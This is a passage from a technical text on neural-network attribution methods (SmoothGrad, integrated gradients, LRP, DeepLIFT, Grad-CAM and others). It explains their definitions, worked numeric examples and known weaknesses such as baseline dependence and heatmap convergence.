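Saliency maps also tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel while altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that such fluctuations cause most of the speckle, although they concede that the scattered pixels might really be important to the network.

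SmoothGrad averages the gradients of n copies of the image, each with different random noise ε added:

Rᵢ = (1/n) × sum over the n copies of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + ε)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies, so a map takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. On 200 randomly chosen images, they judged by eye that SmoothGrad's maps were more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients. This shows that the maps are easier to read, but not that they describe the network better.

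Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that with unlimited samples the average equals the gradient of a smoothed version of f, whose value at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. The scores therefore explain a smoother function than the one the network computes. If the user averages absolute values, as many implementations do, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed function.

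Noise can help with saturation only if it moves some copies of the input to where the function still slopes. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on both features, their sum in the example drops below 1 in about 4 per cent of the copies. The gradient is (1, 1) in those copies and (0, 0) in the rest, so the scores are about (0.04, 0.04). With a standard deviation of 0.5, they are about (0.24, 0.24). The size of the scores therefore depends largely on the noise level. The two features get equal scores at every noise level because SmoothGrad does not weight the gradients by the size of each feature.

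Noise can also push a pixel outside its valid range. For a pure black pixel, half of the samples fall below the minimum value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes to these values part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad's maps, and puts the proportion of this "inherent noise" at up to 12.62 per cent. It adapts the sampling to address this, but keeping pixels within the valid range does not make a noisy photograph resemble the training data.

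### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the gradient along the way. If the baseline is black, the line is a series of images in which the photograph gradually brightens from black to normal. The score of a feature is the distance it travels times its average gradient:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

To prove that the method is complete, let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x.

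1. As α grows, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule h′(α) is the sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.
2. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d.
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side is h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

The argument still holds for a ReLU network if the line meets the network's kinks only at isolated points, because single points do not affect an integral.

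The proof also shows why using a path avoids saturation. If the output differs between the baseline and the input, the gradient must be nonzero somewhere on the path between them. The earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, but its gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average gradient is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full rise in output. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ along the line is 1.5α, which reaches 1 at α = 2/3. Both gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the scores are 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for x₁ and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 for x₂.

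Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. With m = 20, the gradient in the example is 1 at 13 of the points, which gives scores of (0.65, 0.325) and a total of 0.975. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5 per cent of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), so m should be larger if their total is not close to this value.

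They also used the method to find a flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms of the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so the network could not distinguish these atoms.

The map can be unclear even when the scores add up to the correct total. Sarpong and Commey note that the gradient may be near zero along long stretches of the line, which can weaken the scores of important features. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant, adapts the path to the gradients along it. The scores remain complete because the proof holds for any smooth path between the same endpoints, but interchangeable features may no longer receive equal scores.

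### Why reasonable definitions disagree

The table below gives the results for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 0.5). The LIME row uses the weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and the SmoothGrad row uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| LIME | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Shapley value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| RISE | 1 | 3/4 | not meaningful |
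| Saliency map | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.04 | 0.04 | not meaningful |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The feature x₂ adds 0.5 to the output when x₁ is absent and nothing when x₁ is present. Occlusion measures only the case where x₁ is present, while the Shapley value averages the two cases. RISE doesn't measure how much a feature adds, so x₂ gets credit for output that x₁ would have produced anyway. Integrated gradients increases both features together and credits each in proportion to its size until their sum reaches the limit.

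The Shapley value and integrated gradients are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) by changing x₁ and then x₂ gives scores of (1, 0), and changing x₂ first gives (0.5, 0.5). The Shapley value averages these two routes along the edges of the rectangle, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Both methods are complete and treat interchangeable features alike. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they differ more, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They prefer integrated gradients for deep networks, but admit that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

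Every number in the table follows from the function's values and slopes, so all seven methods are implementation-invariant and none of these differences involves an architecture. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that disagreement between methods with different baselines, paths or ways of removing features "reflects the choices, not the model". Such disagreement is common. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

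A user can still have good reasons for choosing one method over another. Occlusion is the right method for someone who wants to know whether the output would have been lower without x₂, which it would not have been. Someone who has to divide the whole output among the features needs a complete method, and must then choose between the edges and the diagonal.

### The baseline

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, RISE and integrated gradients all depend on what replaces a missing feature. If the baseline in the example is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output at the baseline is 0.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients both become (1/4, 1/4), so x₁ no longer scores higher than x₂. The occlusion scores become (0, 0), because setting either feature to its baseline value leaves the sum at 1 or above.

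A plain-colour baseline biases integrated gradients towards pixels that differ from it. Smilkov and colleagues describe a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. With a black baseline, the ball's pixels do not change along the path, so integrated gradients gives them scores of zero. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects, and the average ImageNet photograph, which is a nearly uniform grey, causes it for grey objects.

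A blurred copy of the photograph is another candidate. It keeps the overall colours but removes edges and texture, so the scores mostly measure the contribution of fine detail. If a network recognises a ship partly by a large area of blue water, the water may receive little credit because it stays blue after blurring.

A method called expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. Completeness then means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the baselines, according to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024). For instance, averaging integrated gradients over the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) gives (0.46, 0.29), which adds up to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This avoids favouring a single colour, but the user must now choose a dataset instead of a baseline image. A swan will have different scores when compared with other birds than when compared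 with furniture. Each extra baseline also requires more gradient calculations, unless the software draws a new baseline for every point on the path, which adds sampling noise.

### Masked images as out-of-distribution inputs

A photograph with grey patches is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, so nothing in training tested whether the network's output for it is sensible. If the logit for "goose" falls when a grey square covers the beak, the network may have lost evidence of a goose, or it may be responding to the square itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a patch can even create evidence. For example, an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon.

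Attribution scores can depend heavily on how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose x₂ is always half of x₁ in the training data. Then min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and min(1.5x₁, 1) agree on every example, so fitting the data does not favor either function. At (1, 0.5), the Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4 for the first function and 0 for the second, and its integrated gradients score is 1/3 for the first and 0 for the second. Each score is correct for its own function, but a user who takes it to describe how the network processes real data is relying on how the network happened to extrapolate.

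Gradient methods also have this problem. At (0.4, 0.2), which fits the pattern in the data, the two functions have gradients (1, 1) and (1.5, 0). The gradients differ because changing one feature alone departs from the pattern. Integrated gradients also computes gradients at images much darker than most photographs. The problem probably affects the Shapley value more than occlusion, since many of the subsets it uses leave most of the image missing, whereas occlusion hides only one patch at a time.

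Soft-edged masks, like those in RISE, avoid introducing sharp borders. Blurring a region instead of greying it out also produces a more natural image, but it may not remove the feature. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings and what the blur leaves behind.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* applies this to LIME in a variant called LIME-G, which replaces LIME's grey fill with synthesised content and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Sarpong and Commey describe a related method, FIDO-CA, that searches for an informative mask while a generative model fills in the masked area.

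Generated fills look more realistic, but the scores then depend on the generator as well as the classifier. If the mask hides a swan's beak, a good generator may paint another beak, the classifier's output will barely change, and the beak will seem unimportant. If the generator paints something unusual, the classifier may respond to that. The generator also fills gaps with what usually accompanies the visible features. This resembles Sundararajan and Najmi's averaging over matching examples, which can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. A user must therefore choose between testing the network on strange inputs and getting scores that mix its behaviour with correlations in the data.

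### Superpixels as features

LIME gives one score to each superpixel, so the segmentation determines the features before the network processes any masked images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of classifiers for scanned documents, emphasises that LIME fits its regression to the masks and not to the image itself. If one superpixel contains both a letterhead and the blank paper around it, LIME cannot score them separately, however many masked images it uses.

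The division can also change the scores of regions it does not alter. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a segmentation merges x₁ and x₂ into one superpixel, that superpixel and x₃ each get 1/2, so the score of x₃ rises although the function and the input are unchanged. If integrated gradients is instead computed for the three features first, each gets 1/3, and adding the scores of x₁ and x₂ afterwards gives the merged region 2/3 and leaves x₃ at 1/3. The method XRAI likewise computes integrated gradients for pixels before grouping them into regions.

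*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's segmentation fails when an image is noisy or something partly covers the object. Noise changes the sizes of the superpixels, which changes the areas LIME marks as relevant. LIMEcraft lets the user draw the regions by hand, which helps with medical images such as photographs of skin lesions, but some instability remains. Drawing regions by hand also builds the user's expectations into the explanation. For example, if a doctor outlines a lesion as one region, the explanation will not show that the network relied only on the lesion's left edge.

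Chen and colleagues let users divide the image into superpixels, regular square patches or regions from Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. They acknowledge that the division limits what LiMA's search can find. Square patches do not depend on image content, but they often cut across objects.

### Sampling noise and cost

RISE's scores contain sampling noise even when the network's output is constant. If a network returns 1 for every image, every pixel should score 1, but random masks keep some pixels more often than others. If N masks keep each pixel independently with probability 1/2, the scores have a standard deviation of 1/√N, or about 0.016 for 4,000 masks. Halving the noise requires four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues found background noise in some of their heatmaps, particularly when objects varied in size.

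The following counts are for one image and one class, using the settings described above.

| Method | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64 × 64 square | 442 forward passes |
| LIME, default settings | 1,000 forward passes |
| Shapley value, 50 superpixels, exact | about 10¹⁵ forward passes |
| Shapley value, 50 superpixels, 1,000 random orders | about 50,000 forward passes |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |
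| LiMA, 49 regions | at most 1,660 queries |
| Saliency map | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 of each |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each |

Output-only methods can reuse their masked images for other classes because each forward pass returns every class score. Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each class. For a thousand classes, RISE needs only 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 points needs 50,000 backward passes. LiMA is an exception among output-only methods because its search follows one target and must restart for the next.

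Using fewer features reduces noise and computation but makes the map coarser. Kernel SHAP's regression reduces the number of masks needed for a given accuracy. It also forces the scores to add up to the correct total, so a correct total doesn't show that the user has drawn enough masks. The user can test this more directly by repeating the calculation with new random masks and seeing how much the scores change. This measures only the sampling noise, because runs that use the same grey fill and superpixels share any error these introduce.

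## Scores computed layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one forward and one backward pass, without masked images or a path from a baseline. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, put its speed at hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor. But like other propagation methods, LRP needs a backward rule for every type of layer, so someone must work out which rule suits each new component of an architecture.

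### Conservation and the main rules

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. The backward pass starts by setting the relevance of the target output to its logit. Each unit k then divides its relevance R_k among the units j that feed into it. If R_j←k is the share that goes to unit j, two equations govern the process:

sum over j of R_j←k = R_k

R_j = sum over k of R_j←k

The first equation prevents relevance from appearing or disappearing at a unit. The second sets a unit's relevance equal to the sum of what it receives from the layer above. Every layer therefore has the same total relevance, and the pixel scores add up to the logit. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which is conserved at every junction of a circuit.

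LRP has several rules for setting the individual shares, which conservation does not determine. The rules start from the contribution z_jk = a_j w_jk, the activation of unit j times its weight to unit k. In the table, a raised plus keeps only positive values and a raised minus only negative ones. The sums run over all units l that feed into k.

| Rule | Fraction of R_k that goes to unit j |
|---|---|
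| Basic | z_jk / sum of z_lk |
| ε | z_jk / (sum of z_lk + ε), where ε has the sign of the sum |
| γ | a_j(w_jk + γw⁺_jk) / sum of a_l(w_lk + γw⁺_lk) |
| αβ, with α − β = 1 | α × z⁺_jk / sum of z⁺_lk − β × z⁻_jk / sum of z⁻_lk |

Some versions also add the unit's bias to the denominator. The bias then absorbs part of the relevance, and conservation holds only approximately.

At the input (1, 2), the two-pixel network from the backpropagation example has a logit of 2. This comes entirely from h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), so h₁ receives a relevance of 2. The pixels contribute 3 and −2 to h₁, for a total of 1. The basic rule therefore gives x₁ a score of 3/1 × 2 = 6 and x₂ a score of −2/1 × 2 = −4. Other rules for this last step give different scores.

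| Rule from h₁ to the pixels | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under the basic rule, scores become large when contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then small. The ε-rule limits this by absorbing some of the relevance, half of it in this example. The γ-rule gives more weight to positive contributions, and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative ones. The second pixel then scores 0, although brightening it would lower the logit.

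*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) derives limits for the αβ-rule. When relevance passes through one layer, the positive scores can total at most 1 + β times that relevance, and the negative scores can total no less than −β times it. The scores of 4 and −2 reach both limits. These limits do not depend on the weights, whereas the basic rule has no such limits.

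Gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic rule, 6 and −4. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the two methods agree whenever a network contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, and therefore count the basic rule as a gradient method. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the ε-rule to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model of convection. The scores resemble those from gradient times input and share its implicit baseline of zero, but an ε of 0.1 smooths them by damping the relevance that passes through weakly activated units.

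### Why different layers get different rules

In a deep network, the gradient's noise also carries over into the basic rule's scores. Samek and colleagues attribute this noise to shattered gradients, the tendency of gradients in very deep networks to fluctuate erratically between similar inputs. They reserve the basic rule for the topmost layers and use the ε-rule for fully connected layers. For convolutional layers, where the positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to separate, they recommend the γ- or αβ-rule.

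The first layer needs a rule of its own because the γ- and αβ-rules assume inputs that are zero or positive. ReLUs guarantee this inside the network, but normalised colour values can be negative. One rule for pixels replaces the contribution x_i w_ij with

x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij

where l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values the pixel can take. In ResNet-18's red channel, a mid-grey value of 0 with a weight of 1 contributes nothing under the basic rule. With this rule it contributes 2.12, its distance from the darkest possible red.

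Much of this advice comes from experience with particular networks. Montavon and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. In 2016, Samek and colleagues concluded that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. In their later chapter, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, since this leaves nothing to tune. A user with an objective measure of explanation quality can instead search for the best combination, as Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) do in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*.

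Montavon and colleagues recommend adapting the network to the method by using few fully connected layers, preferring average pooling to max pooling, and forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. If no suitable trained model exists, they suggest training one. This advice may produce better heatmaps, but it doesn't help a user who has to explain a network that is already trained.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

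The rules look like a collection of heuristics, but several of them follow from deep Taylor decomposition. An ordinary Taylor decomposition needs a root point for the whole network, which is hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition performs a separate expansion at each unit instead:

1. Assume that the unit's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant, R_k = a_k c_k. For the target output this is exact, with a constant of 1.
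2. The relevance is then itself a ReLU function of the layer below, with weights w_jk c_k and bias b_k c_k.
3. Choose a reference point ã where this function is zero or small. The first-order terms, (a_j − ã_j) w_jk c_k, are the shares of relevance.
4. Show that the relevance of each lower unit again has the form of an activation times a near-constant, and repeat.

For h₁ in the example, the constant is 2, and each rule corresponds to a different reference point.

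| Rule | Reference point for the input (1, 2) |
|---|---|
| Basic | Just beside (0, 0) |
| ε = 1 | (0.5, 1) |
| γ = 1 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (2/3, 2) |

The terms for γ = 1, for instance, are 2 × 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 and 2 × (−1) × (2 − 1.5) = −1, as before. For α = 1 and β = 0, the search lowers only x₁, the input with a positive weight, until h₁ reaches zero. The αβ-rule has no derivation from a reference point when β is above zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues prefer reference points close to the actual input, because a distant one brings irrelevant factors into the explanation.

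The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but the user must still choose a reference point. Taylor expansions justify four different pairs of scores for the same unit. The derivation for α = 1 and β = 0 also requires biases that are zero or negative. With a positive bias, the unit may stay on even after every positively weighted input has fallen to zero, and the search then finds no root.

Step 4 is the weakest. Montavon and colleagues argue that the factor c_j is nearly constant because two nested sums dilute its dependence on a_j. The argument is plausible for a layer with hundreds of inputs, but it fails in the example. With α = 1 and β = 0, x₁ receives a relevance of 6x₁ − 2x₂, so its factor is 6 − 2x₂/x₁, which is 2 at the input and 0 at the reference point.

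### DeepLIFT, deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Other propagation methods differ from the gradient mainly in how they treat a ReLU.

| Method | What passes back through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The signal, if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass |
| Deconvolution | The signal, if the signal itself is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | The signal, if both are positive |
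| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | The signal times the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline |

In the two-pixel network, the gradient and guided backpropagation both give (6, −2). Deconvolution gives (11, −12), because it also sends a signal through h₂, which was off and did not affect the logit. Discarding negative signals can hide evidence against a class. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example network, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), deconvolution and guided backpropagation always give x₂ a score of 0, even where raising x₂ lowers the output.

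DeepLIFT avoids saturation by measuring changes over a finite distance. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −0.5 at (1, 0.5), while its output falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier of −1/−1.5 = 2/3. This gives the features scores of 2/3 and 1/3, the same as integrated gradients. The rule works for any function of a single input, including sigmoid and tanh. For min(x₁, x₂), however, it gives the entire score to the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately and comes closer to the Shapley value.

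### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains the logit in terms of the last convolutional layer and does not continue back to the pixels. It relies on a particular head, global average pooling followed by one linear layer. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. The logit of class c is then

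s_c = b_c + sum over k of w_ck × (1/Z) × sum over i, j of A_k(i, j)

Both sums are finite, so one can swap them:

s_c = b_c + (1/Z) × sum over i, j of M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = sum over k of w_ck A_k(i, j)

The map M_c is the class activation map (CAM), and its spatial average plus the bias is exactly the logit for class c. CAM works on ResNet-18 without modification because the network ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers, so using CAM requires replacing and retraining the head, and the resulting map explains the modified network rather than the original.

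Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, removes this requirement by replacing the head's weights with averaged gradients:

α_k = (1/Z) × sum over i, j of ∂s_c/∂A_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(sum over k of α_k A_k)

With average pooling and a linear head, every gradient in feature map k equals w_ck/Z, so α_k is also w_ck/Z. Grad-CAM then returns the CAM map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. For any other differentiable head, Grad-CAM still produces a map, but the logit may no longer be a sum of the map's values.

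Suppose a layer has four positions and two feature maps, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), with class weights of 2 and −1 and no bias. The CAM map is (7, −1, −1, −1), and its average of 1 is the logit. The Grad-CAM map is (1.75, 0, 0, 0). It no longer adds up to the logit, and it doesn't show that three positions counted against the class.

Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If a fully connected head gives a feature map a gradient of 1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right, and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0. The feature map then contributes nothing to the explanation, even though it may support the class in one place and count against it in the other.

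Enlarging a 7 × 7 map from ResNet-18's last layer only interpolates between 49 numbers, so two small objects inside one 32 × 32 block share a score. Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the scores from guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that Guided Grad-CAM therefore also discards negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

Grad-CAM++ addresses objects of different sizes. Suppose one feature map responds to a large dog at nine positions and another to a small dog at one, with activations and gradients of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages over all 49 positions, so its weights are 9/49 and 1/49, and the small dog appears nine times fainter. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients g and weights each position by

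g² / (2g² + g³ × sum of the feature map's activations)

The feature maps' weights become 9/11 and 1/3, a ratio of about 2.5. In ResNet-18, average pooling gives all positions of a feature map the same gradient, so the formula weights them equally. It only drops feature maps with negative weights and reduces the weight of those that contribute most.

Both versions also leave the choice of convolutional layer to the user.

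### Rules for normalisation and residual connections

Batch normalisation is a fixed multiplication and addition after training, but it can still cause a propagation rule to assign relevance to the wrong input. Suppose a convolution computes u = 3x₁ − x₂ = 1 at the input (1, 2), and batch normalisation turns this into y = −u + 2 = 1. Passing the relevance through the normalisation unchanged and applying α = 1 and β = 0 to the convolution assigns all of it to x₁. But the two steps together compute y = −3x₁ + x₂ + 2, so x₁ lowers the result and x₂ is the only input that raises it.

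The usual solution is to merge the two layers before running LRP. If the convolution has weights w and bias b, and batch normalisation subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by g and adds h, the merged layer has

new weights = (g/σ) × w

new bias = (g/σ) × (b − μ) + h

The network's output stays the same, so this step is still post-hoc. Pahde and colleagues call it canonisation and extend it to other designs. In DenseNet, a CNN that connects each layer to many later ones, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. They replace this ReLU with one that has an adjusted threshold, so that the normalisation can move past it. If the normalisation comes directly before a convolution that pads its input, the merged bias would have to vary by position, which a standard convolution doesn't allow. They found that canonisation generally helped, but how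 much depended on which aspect of explanation quality they measured.

A residual connection ends in a sum, y = F(x) + x, which LRP can treat as a linear layer with two weights of 1. If F(x) is 3 and x is 1, the basic rule splits a relevance of 4 into 3 for F(x) and 1 for x. If x is −2 instead, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 3 and −2, so cancellation can inflate scores here too.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, handle skip connections by rewriting the network. They copy the skipped values through the intermediate layers so that each layer connects only to the next, and they unfold recurrent networks in a similar way. They then assign relevance to walks, which are sequences of one unit per layer, and scale the total to 1. Adding up the relevance of walks gives the relevance of any group of units, and the scaling makes scores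 from different layers comparable. Xiong and colleagues say the framework applies to any architecture, but they demonstrate it on VGG16, which has no recurrent or residual connections.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, another method with the same goal. Libraries such as PyTorch already record a graph of the operations in each forward pass to compute gradients. DynamicLRP propagates relevance through this graph, so its rules apply to operations instead of named layers. One rule for addition can then serve many architectures, but each operation still needs a rule.

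### Recurrent layers and a model that answers questions

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks read a sequence one element at a time and store information in a memory controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. LRP's rules for weighted sums do not cover such products, so researchers have proposed three ways to divide the relevance between the gate and the signal. The table uses a gate of 0.5, a signal of 2 and a relevance of 1.

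| Rule for products | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the signal | 0 | 1 |
| In proportion to the values | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Samek, Arras and colleagues favour giving all the relevance to the signal, because a gate acts like a connection weight and weights receive no relevance. A Taylor expansion that leaves the gate unchanged and sets the signal to zero gives the same rule. In experiments on language data, this rule clearly outperformed the other two for standard LSTMs, but other rules can work better for LSTMs with a customised design.

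They tested the combination of rules on a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects. A four-layer CNN processes the picture and an LSTM processes the question. A relation network then compares pairs of image positions, taking the question into account, and the model picks one of 28 possible answers. It answered 93.3 per cent of the test questions correctly. They used the ε-rule and the signal rule for the LSTM, and α = 1 and β = 0 for the rest of the model.

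For counting questions, the words that most often ranked among LRP's top three were "what", "how" and "many", whereas for gradient times input they were "things", "objects" and "the". The image heatmaps helped to explain some errors. When asked for the colour of a small purple object largely hidden by a grey cube, the model answered "grey", and the heatmap highlighted the cube. Samek, Arras and colleagues judged the image heatmaps by eye and selected examples where the model was very confident, so these cases provide little evidence of how LRP performs on uncertain predictions.

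### Attention and softmax

Transformers add two difficulties: softmax, and products in which both factors depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (2024) extends LRP to these components within the deep Taylor framework. For softmax, it expands the function around the actual input. If x_i are the scores that enter the softmax, p_i the resulting attention weights and R_i the relevance that arrives at each weight, the relevance passed back is

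x_i × (R_i − p_i × sum of all R_j)

For scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight receives all the relevance, a total of 1, the rule passes back 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first score and nothing to the second. The expansion's constant term absorbs the remaining 0.76, so relevance is not conserved across the scores alone.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of the product of attention weights and values equally between the two factors. This differs from the preferred rule for LSTMs, even though an attention weight, like a gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that equal division makes the scores depend on how the multiplications are grouped. If x₁x₂x₃ = 24 and the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they receive 12, 6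 and 6. Removing one factor at a time gives the same result for both groupings.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Scores can also depend on the implementation in networks without products. The function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) has at least two forms as a ReLU network, where s = x₁ + x₂:

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

The two agree whenever s is at least 0. At the input (1, 0.5), s is 1.5 and both outputs are 1. The ε-rule still gives different scores with a tiny ε and the bias left out of the denominator.

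When the function is written as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), the hidden units have values 1.5 and 0.5. They contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to the output, so these are also their relevances. Each unit's relevance is divided between the inputs in the ratio 1 to 0.5. The inputs receive 1 and 0.5 from the first unit and −1/3 and −1/6 from the second, which gives totals of (2/3, 1/3).

In the form 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the only hidden unit is off because 1 − s is −0.5. The output comes entirely from the constant 1. The hidden unit receives no relevance to pass on, so the scores are (0, 0).

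This is a defect for a user who treats the network purely as a function. Pahde and colleagues attribute such dependence to the design of propagation methods, which pass messages through the network's structure. On this view, the scores contain information about the actual computation, which differs between the two networks. One builds up a value of 1.5 and subtracts 0.5, while the other starts at 1 and subtracts nothing.

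This defence is only partly convincing for the zeros. The hidden unit in the second network is off because the inputs are large. If both were 0, the unit would switch on and the output would fall to 0. The inputs therefore matter to the computation even though no activation passes through the unit. Merging batch normalisation with its neighbours would not make the scores agree, because the two networks contain different ReLUs. Keeping the bias in the denominator does make them agree, but only because both networks then give (0, 0).

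*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a more damaging case for α = 1 and β = 0. It takes a VGG19 network whose class score cannot depend on certain regions of the image and adds two units that collect activations from these regions and cancel each other in the next layer. The output does not change, but the rule ignores the negative unit and sends nearly all the relevance through the positive one to regions that have no influence. The same happens in a network that computes x₁ + 9x₂ − 9x₂ with separate units, where the rule gives x₂ 90 per cent of the relevance at (1, 1). Such scores reflect the network's internal structure but misidentify which inputs affect the prediction.

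### Rules whose heatmaps ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a different problem with rules that pass back only positive relevance. At each layer, these rules multiply the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The heatmap then has the same pattern whatever relevance comes back from the last layers.

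A small example shows how quickly the effect appears. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After three layers, the scores are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). If the shares are instead 160 per cent and −60 per cent, the scores are (5.82, −4.82) and (−4.82, 5.82). Negative shares keep the two classes' scores distinct but also make them grow, much as the basic rule does when contributions cancel.

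Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. They sent random relevance vectors back from the later layers and measured how closely the results aligned, where 1 means the same direction. Every propagation method they examined reached at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule. In another test, the affected methods produced almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because its positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, its heatmaps converged too.

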